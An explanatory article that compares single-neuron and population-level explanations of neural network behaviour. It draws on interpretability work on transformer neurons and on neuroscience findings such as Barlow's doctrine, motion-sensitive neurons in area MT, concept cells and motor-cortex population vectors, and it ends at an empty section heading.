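# Single-neuron versus population-level explanations of neural network behaviour

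## What do single-neuron and population-level explanations claim?

A neural network is a large set of simple elements, called neurons or units, that pass signals to one another through connections of differing strength. Brains are biological neural networks, and artificial neural networks are computer programs with a loosely similar structure, including the large language models behind today's chatbots. Researchers can record some of the neurons in a brain while an animal recognises a face or reaches for food, and they can record every neuron in an artificial network. They disagree about whether to explain the behaviour in terms of single neurons or populations of neurons.

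A single-neuron explanation describes what each relevant neuron responds to and how its activity affects the rest of the network. A population-level explanation takes a pattern across many neurons as its unit, and its defenders hold that describing the neurons one at a time misses what matters. Both sides accept that almost any behaviour involves many neurons. A list of two hundred neurons is still a single-neuron explanation if each entry makes sense without the others.

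### Neurons, activation vectors and directions

A biological neuron emits brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and experimenters often summarise its activity as a rate in spikes per second. An artificial neuron has a number, called its activation. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), three neurons in one layer have activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron in the next layer multiplies these by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get 0.666. A fixed rule called ReLU then turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with different weights has an activation of 1.57. A third has a weighted sum of about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

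The list (0.67, 1.57, 0) is the layer's activation vector, which contains the values of all its neurons at one moment. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and researchers can measure or change activity along it. With weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0, the activity along the direction is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 1.57, or about 1.66. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) calls a direction "present" in a vector when this value is far above zero. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

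Neurons and directions are closely related, because the incoming weights of any neuron define a direction in the layer before it. Whatever the neuron responds to is therefore already a population pattern in that earlier layer. It is still an open question whether the combinations worth naming are those that the network's own neurons respond to or others that an investigator has to find.

### Local, sparse and distributed codes

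Suppose a network has ten neurons, each either on or off, and uses them to represent one thing at a time. In a local code, each neuron stands for one thing, so the network can represent 10 things. If each pair of active neurons stands for one thing, it can represent 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. If any pattern can stand for a thing, it can represent 2¹⁰, or 1,024, counting the pattern in which every neuron is off. With a hundred neurons, these totals rise to 100, 4,950 and more than 10³⁰.

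The last two schemes are distributed codes, in which a pattern over several neurons represents each thing and each neuron takes part in many patterns. An observer therefore learns less from one neuron. Under the pair scheme, every neuron belongs to nine pairs, so learning that neuron 3 is on narrows 45 possibilities to nine. Under the any-pattern scheme, it narrows 1,024 possibilities to 512.

In a sparse code, few neurons are active at any one time. A code can be both sparse and distributed. In the pair scheme, for example, only two of the ten neurons are active at once, and each neuron belongs to nine pairs. Much of the dispute concerns codes like this, in which one active neuron doesn't identify what is being represented but narrows the possibilities considerably.

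The counts show only what ten neurons could represent in principle, and they assume that one thing is present at a time. A local code can represent three things together by switching on three neurons, but a code that already uses every pattern for a single thing has none left for combinations. Real neurons also have graded, noisy activity, which makes similar patterns easy to confuse.

### The neuron of a modern language model

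Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer adds to that vector in two steps. An attention block moves information between positions, and then an MLP block processes each position separately through a large set of hidden units. In a transformer, "neuron" means one of these hidden units. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, has 442,368 neurons (12,288 in each of its 36 layers), according to *Neuron Persona Library*, an online neuron catalogue.

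In current models the neuron usually has a gate. Gerstner and Schütze describe it through three weight vectors, which training sets and which then stay fixed: a gate vector, a linear input vector and an output vector. The model first rescales the running state; call the result x. Multiplying x by the gate vector, entry by entry, and summing gives one number, the gate reading. The same operation with the input vector gives another. The gate reading then passes through a smooth function named Swish, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. The activation is the product:

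activation = Swish(gate reading) × input reading

Finally the model multiplies the output vector by the activation and adds the result to the running state.

With a gate reading of 3 and an input reading of 2, Swish gives about 2.86 and the activation is about 5.7. If the input reading is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same vector it added before. If the gate reading is −3, Swish gives about −0.14, and the activation is close to zero for either input reading. So a strong activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs have opposite effects.

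Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate vector matches the state "a verb should come next" and whose input and output vectors both match the word *review*. When the context calls for a verb, the neuron strengthens *review* if it is already a candidate, and pushes the state further from *review* if it already points away from it. When no verb is expected, the neuron does very little.

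Any such neuron can then be described by when it becomes active and what it adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, combine the two in the phrase "context-gated steering vector". One description can look much tidier than the other. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), shows a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics look unrelated, and an automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

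A neuron that responds strongly to several inputs that look unrelated is polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a small language model, Geva and colleagues found that neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites this result among the observations behind the modern debate. Polysemanticity is an observation, and one proposed explanation for it is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the number of "unrelated" inputs depends on what counts as one concept, and that responses may turn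 out to share a regularity once one knows what computation they serve. The "John" neuron is an example of such a regularity.

### Information, cause and explanation

Claims about neurons come in three strengths, which writers on both sides often run together.

The weakest claim about a single neuron is that it carries information about something. If a neuron is more active for snowy photographs than for others, an observer can use its activity to guess whether a photograph contains snow. This doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses that information.

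A stronger claim is that the neuron causes the behaviour, or helps to, and testing this requires an intervention. The standard one in artificial networks is ablation, which sets a neuron's activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs, to see what changes. The choice matters because the neuron's activity may rarely be zero, in which case some of the damage from zeroing it may come from putting the network in an abnormal state. Feucht and Bau report that in a network that sorts photographs by scene, zeroing a single unit that responded to snow lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent.

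Experimenters can also increase a neuron's activity, but the causal claim then needs more care. *Neuron Persona Library* took each neuron of Qwen3-8B, added or subtracted its output vector at up to 1.25 times the typical length of the running state, and asked the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. One neuron in layer 7 produced the answer "I am a smallpox virus." A single neuron's output vector can therefore redirect a whole reply, at least at that strength. But the neuron never reaches that strength when the model answers normally, or the model would give such answers without the intervention, so the experiment doesn't show how the model arrives at its ordinary reply.

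The third claim is that describing the neuron explains the behaviour. The snow unit helps the network recognise some ski resorts, but "this unit responds to snow" doesn't explain how the network recognises the others, or how it tells a ski resort from a snowy street. According to Tigges and colleagues, an explanation by neurons in a language model would have failed if neurons seldom played an identifiable role, so that only clusters or directions made sense; if each neuron responded to a range of inputs too mixed for any short description; or if the descriptions were too loose to predict when a neuron becomes active and how strongly. A neuron could have all of these problems and still pass an ablation test.

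### When a response counts as a representation

Neuroscientists say that neurons "represent" things but do not agree on what evidence would establish this. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts that evidence under four criteria: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. In its running example, s is the ripeness of an apple, r is the neural response, and n is any other property, such as colour.

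Three of the criteria use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H of a variable measures how uncertain one is about its value before observing it. The mutual information I between two variables measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

- Sensitivity is I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes.
- Specificity is I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the response's own variation that ripeness accounts for.
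- Invariance to colour is 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). It equals 1 when, among apples of the same ripeness, colour makes no difference to the response.

A neuron might fire at a different rate for each of four equally common kinds of apple: ripe red, ripe green, unripe red and unripe green. Ripeness has an entropy of 1 bit, and the firing rate reveals it without error, so sensitivity is 1. The response has an entropy of 2 bits, only one of which concerns ripeness, so specificity is 0.5. Among ripe apples, colour determines the rate, so invariance to colour is 0. The neuron carries perfect information about ripeness but is a poor candidate for representing ripeness as such.

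The figures depend on which properties the experimenter varies. If all the red apples in a study are ripe and all the green ones are not, a neuron that tracks colour will look like a ripeness neuron. Pohl and colleagues recommend using a variety that may stay green when ripe, so that colour and ripeness vary separately.

Functionality requires that later processes use the response, for instance in deciding whether to eat the apple. This is a causal requirement, so correlations alone cannot show whether it is met. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain area that only receives activity spilling over from the area that does the processing. Recordings there would predict both the apple's ripeness and the eating, even though the area plays no part in judging the ripeness or in the eating. The best evidence comes from changing the response directly while keeping the stimulus and the task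 the same. When experimenters stimulated place cells, hippocampal neurons that become active at particular locations, animals behaved as if they were at the corresponding location when they were somewhere else.

None of this favours single neurons or populations in advance, because r may be one neuron's firing rate or a whole activation vector, but the choice can change the answer. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, individual neurons respond to the orientation of a striped pattern, but the strength of the response also depends on contrast. Berens and colleagues, whose work Pohl and colleagues review, could read orientation from the population regardless of contrast. As a simplified example, suppose that a faint pattern makes two neurons fire at rates of 10 and 5, and a bold pattern at the same angle makes them fire at 40 and 20. A rate of 10 in the first neuron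 is ambiguous, because a bold pattern at a less favoured angle could also produce it. The ratio of the two rates, however, is 2 at both contrasts.

A search that tests each neuron in isolation can therefore miss information carried by the pattern of activity across neurons. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a powerful statistical decoder may extract information from a population that no later stage of the brain extracts. For this reason, many neuroscientists use only linear decoders, which compute a weighted sum that a single downstream neuron could also compute.

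### Four meanings of "population-level"

A "population-level" explanation sometimes just names a group of neurons. Feucht and Bau describe an image-generating network, trained on pictures of churches, in which zeroing twenty units removed more than half of the tree pixels from a generated picture. No single unit did this, so the effect belongs to the group. But each of the twenty could still be a tree unit, so the result is compatible with single-neuron explanation.

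Proposing a direction or a subspace (the set of all combinations of a few directions) is bolder, because the claim depends on how the neurons are weighted as well as which ones are included. The weighted sum may follow a property closely even when no neuron in it shows a clear pattern on its own. Researchers often look for such directions in language models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

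Other researchers study the shape of activity, such as which stimuli produce similar activation vectors or whether the vectors lie on a curved surface. Some study its course over time, such as the path the vector follows while an animal prepares and makes a movement. These explanations need not refer to individual neurons. For example, rotating the axes of the space would change every neuron's responses but preserve the straight-line distances between vectors.

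In the remaining sense, a group of neurons carries a probability distribution. On this view, their joint activity gives a probability for each possible orientation of the stripes, including how widely the probability spreads when the stripes are hard to see. The neurons therefore also represent the observer's uncertainty, which Pohl and colleagues treat separately because it belongs to a belief about the world and not to the world itself. A psychologist can also describe behaviour in terms of probabilities without saying which neurons carry them.

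Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. If a behaviour survives the loss of any single neuron, several neurons contribute to it, but this does not show whether their activity forms a direction, traces a path or encodes a probability.

A network can be easier to read at one level than at another. In visual cortex, orientation can be read independently of contrast from the population but not from a single cell. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two levels inside the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for circuits, small sets of connected units that account for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They searched among the activations of the hidden neurons, and separately among the coordinates of the block's output, which is the sum of the neurons' output vectors, each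 scaled by that neuron's activation. The circuits were about 100 times smaller among the activations, although only one step of arithmetic separates the two. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is because the hidden neurons form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the network's own operations single out, and the output coordinates do not. A person can go through a circuit of a few hundred units by hand. Someone who looked only at the output coordinates would have found tens of thousands, and might reasonably have concluded that the block had no readable parts.

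## What was the evidence that single brain cells can explain perception?

In 1959 the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that the frog's retina has five classes of output neuron, each responding to a different pattern of light in space and time. The British neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who had worked on the same neurons, recalls in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that he at first believed little of the report. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he built a general account of perception on findings of this kind.

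### Barlow's neuron doctrine

Barlow summarized the account in five claims, which he called dogmas while admitting that they were speculative. The claims rely on trigger features, the particular patterns that make sensory neurons fire.

1. To understand the nervous system, one has to study how neurons affect one another, and not larger things such as brain regions or smaller ones such as molecules. Anyone who accepts this expects behaviour to follow from the organised pattern of those interactions.
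2. The senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. This commits its holder to a sparse code.
3. Trigger features match redundant patterns in the animal's surroundings, meaning patterns in which one part predicts the rest, as with the points along an edge. Both development and experience produce the match, so a neuron's responses should make sense in the light of the world the animal lives in.
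4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons. Each of these stands for something about as complex as what a word stands for, so an observer should be able to say what each one means.
5. When such a neuron fires fast, its trigger feature is very likely to be present. The firing rate therefore expresses certainty, and not, for example, size or brightness.

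Barlow proposed that several neurons are active for each percept, not that every object has a neuron of its own. The neurons would be combined like words. A speaker describes a scene with a handful of words from a vocabulary of thousands, and reuses the same words for other scenes. Similarly, a red bicycle might activate a few high-level neurons, some of which would also respond to a red car. The doctrine differs from a fully distributed code because each of those neurons has a meaning by itself.

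Later recordings support the prediction of sparseness, at least early in the visual system. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) measured a large, dense population of neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake monkeys. Only about 0.5 per cent of the neurons responded at or above half their maximum to any given natural image, but they carried enough information to tell complex images apart. This sparseness is only weak evidence that each neuron has a word-like meaning, since a sparse code can also be distributed.

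David Marr, a founder of computational vision research, objected to the doctrine on other grounds. In a longer version of the first dogma, Barlow held that describing a neuron's activity, its influence on other neurons and its response to their influence is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". In a reply reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the neurons do, but thought that the dogma left out the computational theory, which explains what problem the system solves and why its method works. This objection would hold even if every neuron had a clear meaning, and it applies equally to population-level descriptions that give only the pattern of activity.

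### Comparing a neuron with a monkey

Barlow's account depends on individual neurons being reliable, but physiologists had long thought of them as noisy. Most earlier studies had found that cortical neurons were considerably less sensitive than whole animals, and that only the best neurons came close. But those studies usually compared neurons and animals measured at different times, under different conditions and often in different species. Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989) instead recorded from neurons while monkeys were making perceptual judgements, and reported the work in *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*. *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) gives the full method and the results for 216 neurons in three monkeys.

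The neurons were in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex in which about 90 per cent of neurons respond much more to one direction of motion than to the opposite one. In each trial the monkey stared at a fixed point while a cloud of dots flickered elsewhere on the screen for two seconds. Some of the dots moved together and the rest appeared at random positions. The proportion moving together, called the coherence, set the difficulty. Two lights then came on, and the monkey looked towards one to report the direction. It got a drop of water or juice if it was right.

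Britten and colleagues tailored the display to whichever neuron they were recording. They placed the dots over its receptive field, the part of the visual scene it responds to, and moved them at its preferred speed, either in its preferred direction or in the opposite one. This made the neuron as likely as possible to contribute to the judgement.

To score the neuron, the experimenters counted its spikes in every trial. Suppose that at one coherence it fires 30, 40 and 50 spikes in three trials of preferred motion, and 20, 25 and 35 in three trials of opposite motion. The count for preferred motion is higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, so the neuron scores 8/9, or 89 per cent. An ideal observer would be right this often if it compared the neuron with an imaginary one of opposite preference and chose the direction preferred by whichever fired more spikes. The score is the area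 under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from 50 per cent, when the two sets of counts are alike, to 100 per cent, when they do not overlap.

Repeating this at each coherence gives a performance curve for the neuron, and the monkey's choices give another. Britten and colleagues described both with the same formula:

p = 1 − 0.5 × exp[−(c/α)^β]

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, c is the coherence and β sets how steeply performance rises. The threshold, α, is the coherence at which p reaches 82 per cent. One neuron had a threshold of 4.4 per cent and a slope, β, of 1.30, while the monkey had a threshold of 6.1 per cent and a slope of 1.17 in the same trials. At a coherence of 12.8 per cent, the fitted curves give a probability of a correct answer of 99 per cent for the neuron and about 95 per cent for the monkey.

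Across the 216 neurons, a neuron's threshold averaged 1.19 times the monkey's. For 109 of them, the neuron's curve and the monkey's were statistically indistinguishable. Some neurons did much better than the monkey, including one with a threshold of 4.7 per cent when the monkey's was 13.0. Another did much worse, and had a threshold of 27.0 per cent when the monkey's was 3.1. Newsome and colleagues had concluded from the earlier data that a relatively small number of neurons could support the judgement.

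The match between neurons and monkeys is much closer on average than in individual cases. A neuron's sensitivity only weakly predicted the monkey's threshold in the same session (the correlation was 0.29, and most of that came from differences among the three monkeys). The scoring also gives the neuron two advantages. It assumes an equally good partner, and the ideal observer is set up in advance to use the right neuron, whereas the monkey's brain has to find the right neurons among a great many.

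The result is also puzzling, because averaging N equally sensitive neurons with independent noise should lower the threshold by a factor of √N. A monkey that averaged a hundred such neurons should be ten times as sensitive as one neuron. A monkey that does no better than a typical MT neuron may be using only a few neurons, or it may be using many whose noise is partly shared or some of which are insensitive. Comparing the two performance curves does not show which explanation is right.

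### From a neuron's signal to a judgement

A matching curve shows that the information is available in the neuron, and the brain may still ignore it. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, proposed seven criteria for saying that a neuron or a set of neurons plays a critical role in a perceptual judgement:

1. The experimenter measures the neurons and the subject's judgements in directly comparable ways.
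2. The neurons fire differently for the different stimuli while the subject is doing the task.
3. These differences are reliable enough to account for the subject's precision.
4. When the same stimulus is repeated, chance variation in firing predicts the judgement.
5. Interfering with the firing, for instance by electrical stimulation, changes the judgement.
6. The firing does not depend on the movement the subject uses to report the judgement.
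7. Removing some or all of the neurons impairs the judgement, however slightly or briefly.

Britten and colleagues' comparison addresses comparability and reliability. To test whether chance variation in a neuron's firing predicts a monkey's choices, researchers repeat a weak stimulus many times. Both the monkey's answer and the neuron's spike count vary between trials. The choice probability is the proportion of trials in which an ideal observer could predict the monkey's answer from the spike count alone. In MT it averaged 56 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing, and reached about 70 for the best neurons. If a single neuron had determined the monkey's answer, its choice probability would have been 100 per cent. Parker and Newsome report that a simulation reproduced the monkeys' thresholds and the choice probabilities when it pooled at least 70 to 100 neurons, including many insensitive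 ones.

Touch provides a much more striking example. In an experiment by Vallbo and Johansson (1976), which Parker and Newsome review, a volunteer tried to detect tiny indentations of the skin while an electrode recorded from one nerve fibre in the arm. In 30 presentations of a 10-micrometre indentation, the fibre fired on 17 and the volunteer felt 16, and the two disagreed on only one presentation. A single spike in one fibre seems to have determined whether the volunteer felt the indentation. But Parker and Newsome knew of no other example so clear, and they called for the experiment to be repeated systematically. In the creases of the palm, fibres were just as sensitive as in the fingertips, but the person's threshold was about ten times higher than the fibre's, so the nerve carried information that the person could not use.

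Spikes that predict choices are only correlated with them, so stimulating the neurons is a more direct test of the link. MT neurons with similar preferred directions lie together in columns, and a small current through an electrode activates part of a column. In one experiment, stimulating an "up" column made a monkey report upward motion more often. When the experimenters moved the electrode 300 micrometres into a "down" column, stimulation made the monkey report downward motion more often. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) later found that stimulation shifted choices towards the neurons' preferred direction at 15 of 20 sites.

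These experiments show that activity in MT helps to cause judgements of motion, and that the preferred direction measured in single neurons predicts the effect of stimulation. They do not show that one neuron is enough, since the current reaches many at once. Experiments on human touch came closer to showing this. When experimenters stimulated what appeared to be a single fibre, people felt a light indentation. In about half of the experiments, they felt it at the spot where the fibre responded to real touch. Critics have questioned whether the current reached only one fibre.

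### Neurons for people and places

Motion direction is a simple property, but Barlow's doctrine also requires neurons with meanings as rich as those of words. The best evidence for these comes from people with epilepsy. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight patients who had electrodes implanted to find where their seizures began. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

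Each round of recording began with about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, along with others chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers noted which pictures produced a response and later, usually on the same day, showed three to eight different versions of each of those subjects. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each, and the patient pressed a key to say whether it contained a human face.

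The 21 later sessions yielded 993 signals. Of these, 343 came from single neurons, and 650 combined the activity of a few neighbouring neurons that the equipment could not separate. In all, 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and each responded on average to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures shown. Fifty-one signals were invariant, meaning that they responded to a particular subject across very different pictures. The subject was a person for 38 signals, a landmark for six, an animal for five and a food for two.

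The most famous of these neurons responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It responded weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. It was almost silent before her picture appeared, then fired about five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds afterwards. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume and her written name. It did not respond to other people dressed as Catwoman. Shared visual features could not explain why it responded to both her face and her written name. Of the 132 responsive signals, eight responded to both a person or object and the matching written name, but to no other names.

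One recording suggests that the response depends on what the patient thinks a picture shows. A combined signal from several neurons responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to a Baha'i temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The buildings' resemblance could explain the response to the temple, but not to the words.

### Grandmother cells and the sampling argument

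Newspapers and popular science writers soon connected these neurons with the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to one's grandmother and nothing else. The idea is much older than the recordings. In *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga traces it to the "pontifical" neuron of the psychologist William James and compares it with Barlow's "cardinal" cells. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the modern versions date from the 1960s, when Lettvin, who had studied the frog's retina, named the grandmother cell, and Jerzy Konorski independently proposed "gnostic" cells, or groups of cells, for complex stimuli such as categories of object.

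Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found grandmother cells, neurons that each respond to only one person or object. Some of the signals they recorded occurred in response to more than one person, and a session of about half an hour could test only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. They also pointed out that if each neuron responded to only one subject, they would have been unlikely to find a subject that activated one in so short a search.

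A rough calculation shows how strong this sampling argument is. Suppose, for illustration, that the region has 100 million neurons and the patient knows 10,000 people, places and things. If exactly one neuron responded to each known thing, then recording 993 neurons and testing about 94 things on each would produce about 0.001 matches. The researchers found 51, or about one match per 1,800 pairings of a neuron with a thing. At that rate, about 55,000 neurons would respond to Jennifer Aniston, and each neuron would respond to five or six of the 10,000 things.

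The true rate is probably lower, because the pictures favoured subjects that the patients knew well and many signals combined several neurons. A lower rate weakens the claim that each neuron responds to several subjects much more than the claim that many neurons respond to the same subject. If the estimated rate were a hundred times too high, about 550 neurons would still respond to Aniston. But the average neuron would respond to far less than one of the 10,000 things, so the few neurons that responded at all might respond to only one subject each.

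Direct observation supports the second claim, with some qualifications. Eight of the 51 invariant signals responded to two people, or to a person and an object, but six of these were combined signals in which two neurons could have been responding separately. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *A theory of the brain*, which argues for single-neuron meanings, cites one neuron that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower and another that responded to both a spider and a snake. The members of each pair are related, unlike the cats and cars that activate a single neuron in the image model. These neurons may stand for something broader than one individual, or respond to one thing because it brings another to mind.

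Barwich (2019) notes in *The Value of Failure in Science* that some researchers defend the grandmother cell by arguing that it remains plausible, but considers this too weak a reason to accept it. Nobody can show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing everything a person knows. Many researchers now use the term "concept cell" for a neuron that responds to a subject in different forms, even if many other neurons respond to the same subject.

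### Concept cells in thought and sleep

Later recordings found that the invariance extended to spoken names. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which defends grandmother cells, describes a neuron that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written name and to a computer voice saying it. Another neuron responded in the same way to the television host Oprah Winfrey, but also responded more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

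Concept cells can also become active when their subject is not on the screen. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) studied 61 of these cells in twelve patients who were comparing pictures (*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*). Of these cells, 33 responded, after a delay, to pictures of something else, but only when the task required a comparison with the cell's preferred subject. A list of the pictures that activate a cell is therefore incomplete without a description of the person's task.

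In the largest of these studies, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (November 2026), Niediek, Reber and colleagues recorded 1,415 signals in 17 patients, again from both single neurons and small groups of neurons. Of these signals, 339 responded to at least one picture. The researchers set aside 25 that responded to more than one. They classed 86 of the remaining 314 as concept cells because these also responded to the written name of the picture's subject. The patients then learned a story that linked six to twelve of the pictures, and later recalled the items in order. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells became more active in the five seconds before their subject appeared on the screen, while the patient was still trying to recall it.

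During deep sleep that night, concept cells for the subjects of the story became active together, but not in the order of the story. The time lags between them could allow their connections to change. Niediek and colleagues add that any of the unresponsive neurons might have qualified as a concept cell if the study had included the right picture. The number of concept cells a study finds therefore depends partly on its choice of pictures.

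Some recordings in the region don't point to such specific neurons. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) used a statistical model to read five visual categories from 721 neurons in 24 people, and found the information spread over many of the neurons. The two results are compatible, because a category such as "animal" covers many different animals, and a model that combines neurons can use weak signals that a search for strong, selective responses would miss.

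All these studies of concept cells recorded activity without changing it, so they show what information the neurons carry but cannot establish its effects. There is even some evidence that the neurons are not necessary for perceiving pictures. As Quian Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge, people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images. The neurons also respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, which is late for initial image analysis. Quian Quiroga and colleagues instead link them to turning what a person sees into lasting memories.

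If stimulating or silencing a single concept cell had no effect, the result would be hard to interpret. If thousands of neurons respond to Jennifer Aniston, a patient could recognise and remember her just as well after losing any one of them, even if each normally contributes.

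## Why do many neuroscientists now take the population as the unit?

A concept cell responds to only a few pictures in a hundred, but the neurophysiologist Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found far less selective cells in the part of the monkey motor cortex that controls the arm. In a 1986 experiment, monkeys reached from a central button to whichever of eight other buttons lit up. Of the 282 cells studied, 224 each had a preferred direction of reach. They fired fastest for reaches in that direction and more slowly the further a reach departed from it. No cell fired for only one direction, but the monkeys could still aim precisely.

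### The population vector

A simple formula describes these cells:

firing rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the reach and the cell's preferred direction, b is the rate for a reach at right angles to that direction, and k sets how strongly the rate depends on direction. Take a cell that prefers upward movement, with b = 20 and k = 10. A reach to the right, 30 degrees above the horizontal, is 60 degrees from straight up, so the cell fires 25 spikes per second. But it fires at the same rate for the mirror-image reach to the left, so nobody could tell the direction from this cell alone.

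Georgopoulos and colleagues treated each cell's activity as a vote for its preferred direction. The vote is an arrow along that direction, and its length is the cell's rate minus b. If the rate is below b, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

P = Σ (rateᵢ − bᵢ) Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the preferred direction of cell i.

Suppose three more cells, with the same b and k, prefer right, left and down. During the same reach they fire at 28.7, 11.3 and 15 spikes per second. The "right" cell adds 8.7 to the right. The "left" cell fires at 8.7 below b, so it also adds 8.7 to the right. The "up" and "down" cells each add 5 upwards. The total is 17.3 to the right and 10 upwards, which gives an arrow at 30 degrees.

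The population vector computed from all 224 cells pointed very close to the direction of the reach. In related experiments, it pointed towards the target while the monkey was still waiting to move.

This is a population code, but each cell still has its own meaning, and a list of preferred directions would explain the whole scheme. It is less clear whether the brain uses those preferred directions. *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex* reviews evidence that similar tuning appears when monkeys resist a force without moving the arm, and that changing the arm's posture can alter a cell's tuning. Some researchers therefore regard preferred directions as a by-product of controlling muscles. An experimenter can compute the population vector in either case, so being able to compute it doesn't show that the nervous system does.

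### How much averaging helps

Populations may also matter because single neurons are noisy. In the moving-dot experiment, monkeys did no better on average than a typical neuron in area MT, although averaging many neurons should have made them much more sensitive. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, attributed this to noise that the neurons share, which averaging cannot remove even when the correlation is weak. They recorded from pairs of neurons at once while repeating the same stimulus, and found that the spike counts of a pair tended to rise and fall together, with a mean correlation of 0.12.

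Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, give the formula. If N neurons each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation c, then the variance of their average is

(σ²/N) × [1 + c(N − 1)]

If the noise in N neurons is uncorrelated and each neuron has noise variance σ², the variance of their average response is σ²/N, which shrinks towards zero as neurons are added. If the noise in each pair of neurons has a positive correlation c, the variance never falls below cσ². When all the neurons respond equally strongly to the stimulus, averaging leaves the signal unchanged, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of √(N / [1 + c(N − 1)]). For large N this factor approaches 1/√c, which is about 2.9 when c = 0.12.

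| Neurons averaged | Improvement if c = 0 | Improvement if c = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 2.9 times |

Pooling neurons to reduce noise brings little further benefit beyond about 100 neurons. In *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization*, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) suggested that pools of about this size may be the basic signalling units of the cortex. They concluded that if a hundred neighbours carry much the same signal, any one of them is a fair sample of the pool, which is encouraging for researchers who record from one neuron at a time. Noise alone is therefore a poor reason to give up single-neuron explanations.

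The limit of 2.9 applies only if the brain averages the neurons' responses, and Abbott and Dayan point out that other ways of combining them can avoid it. Suppose half of the neurons prefer upward motion and half prefer downward, and all share some noise. Subtracting one half's responses from the other's cancels the shared noise but keeps the difference that the stimulus makes. The variance of this combination is (σ²/N)(1 − c), which keeps shrinking as neurons are added. For 100 neurons with c = 0.12, it is about fifteen times smaller than the variance of the average.

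In Abbott and Dayan's models, the information in a population generally grew in proportion to its size, provided that the neurons differed in what they responded to. The models used simple forms of noise, however, and left open how a brain might best combine the neurons' responses. No weighting of those responses can remove shared noise that changes every neuron's response exactly as a real change in the stimulus would. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* reports that correlations restrict what neurons can convey about visual depth.

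Subtraction works because the neurons differ, so the useful signal is in the pattern of activity rather than its overall level.

### Mixed selectivity and the exclusive-or problem

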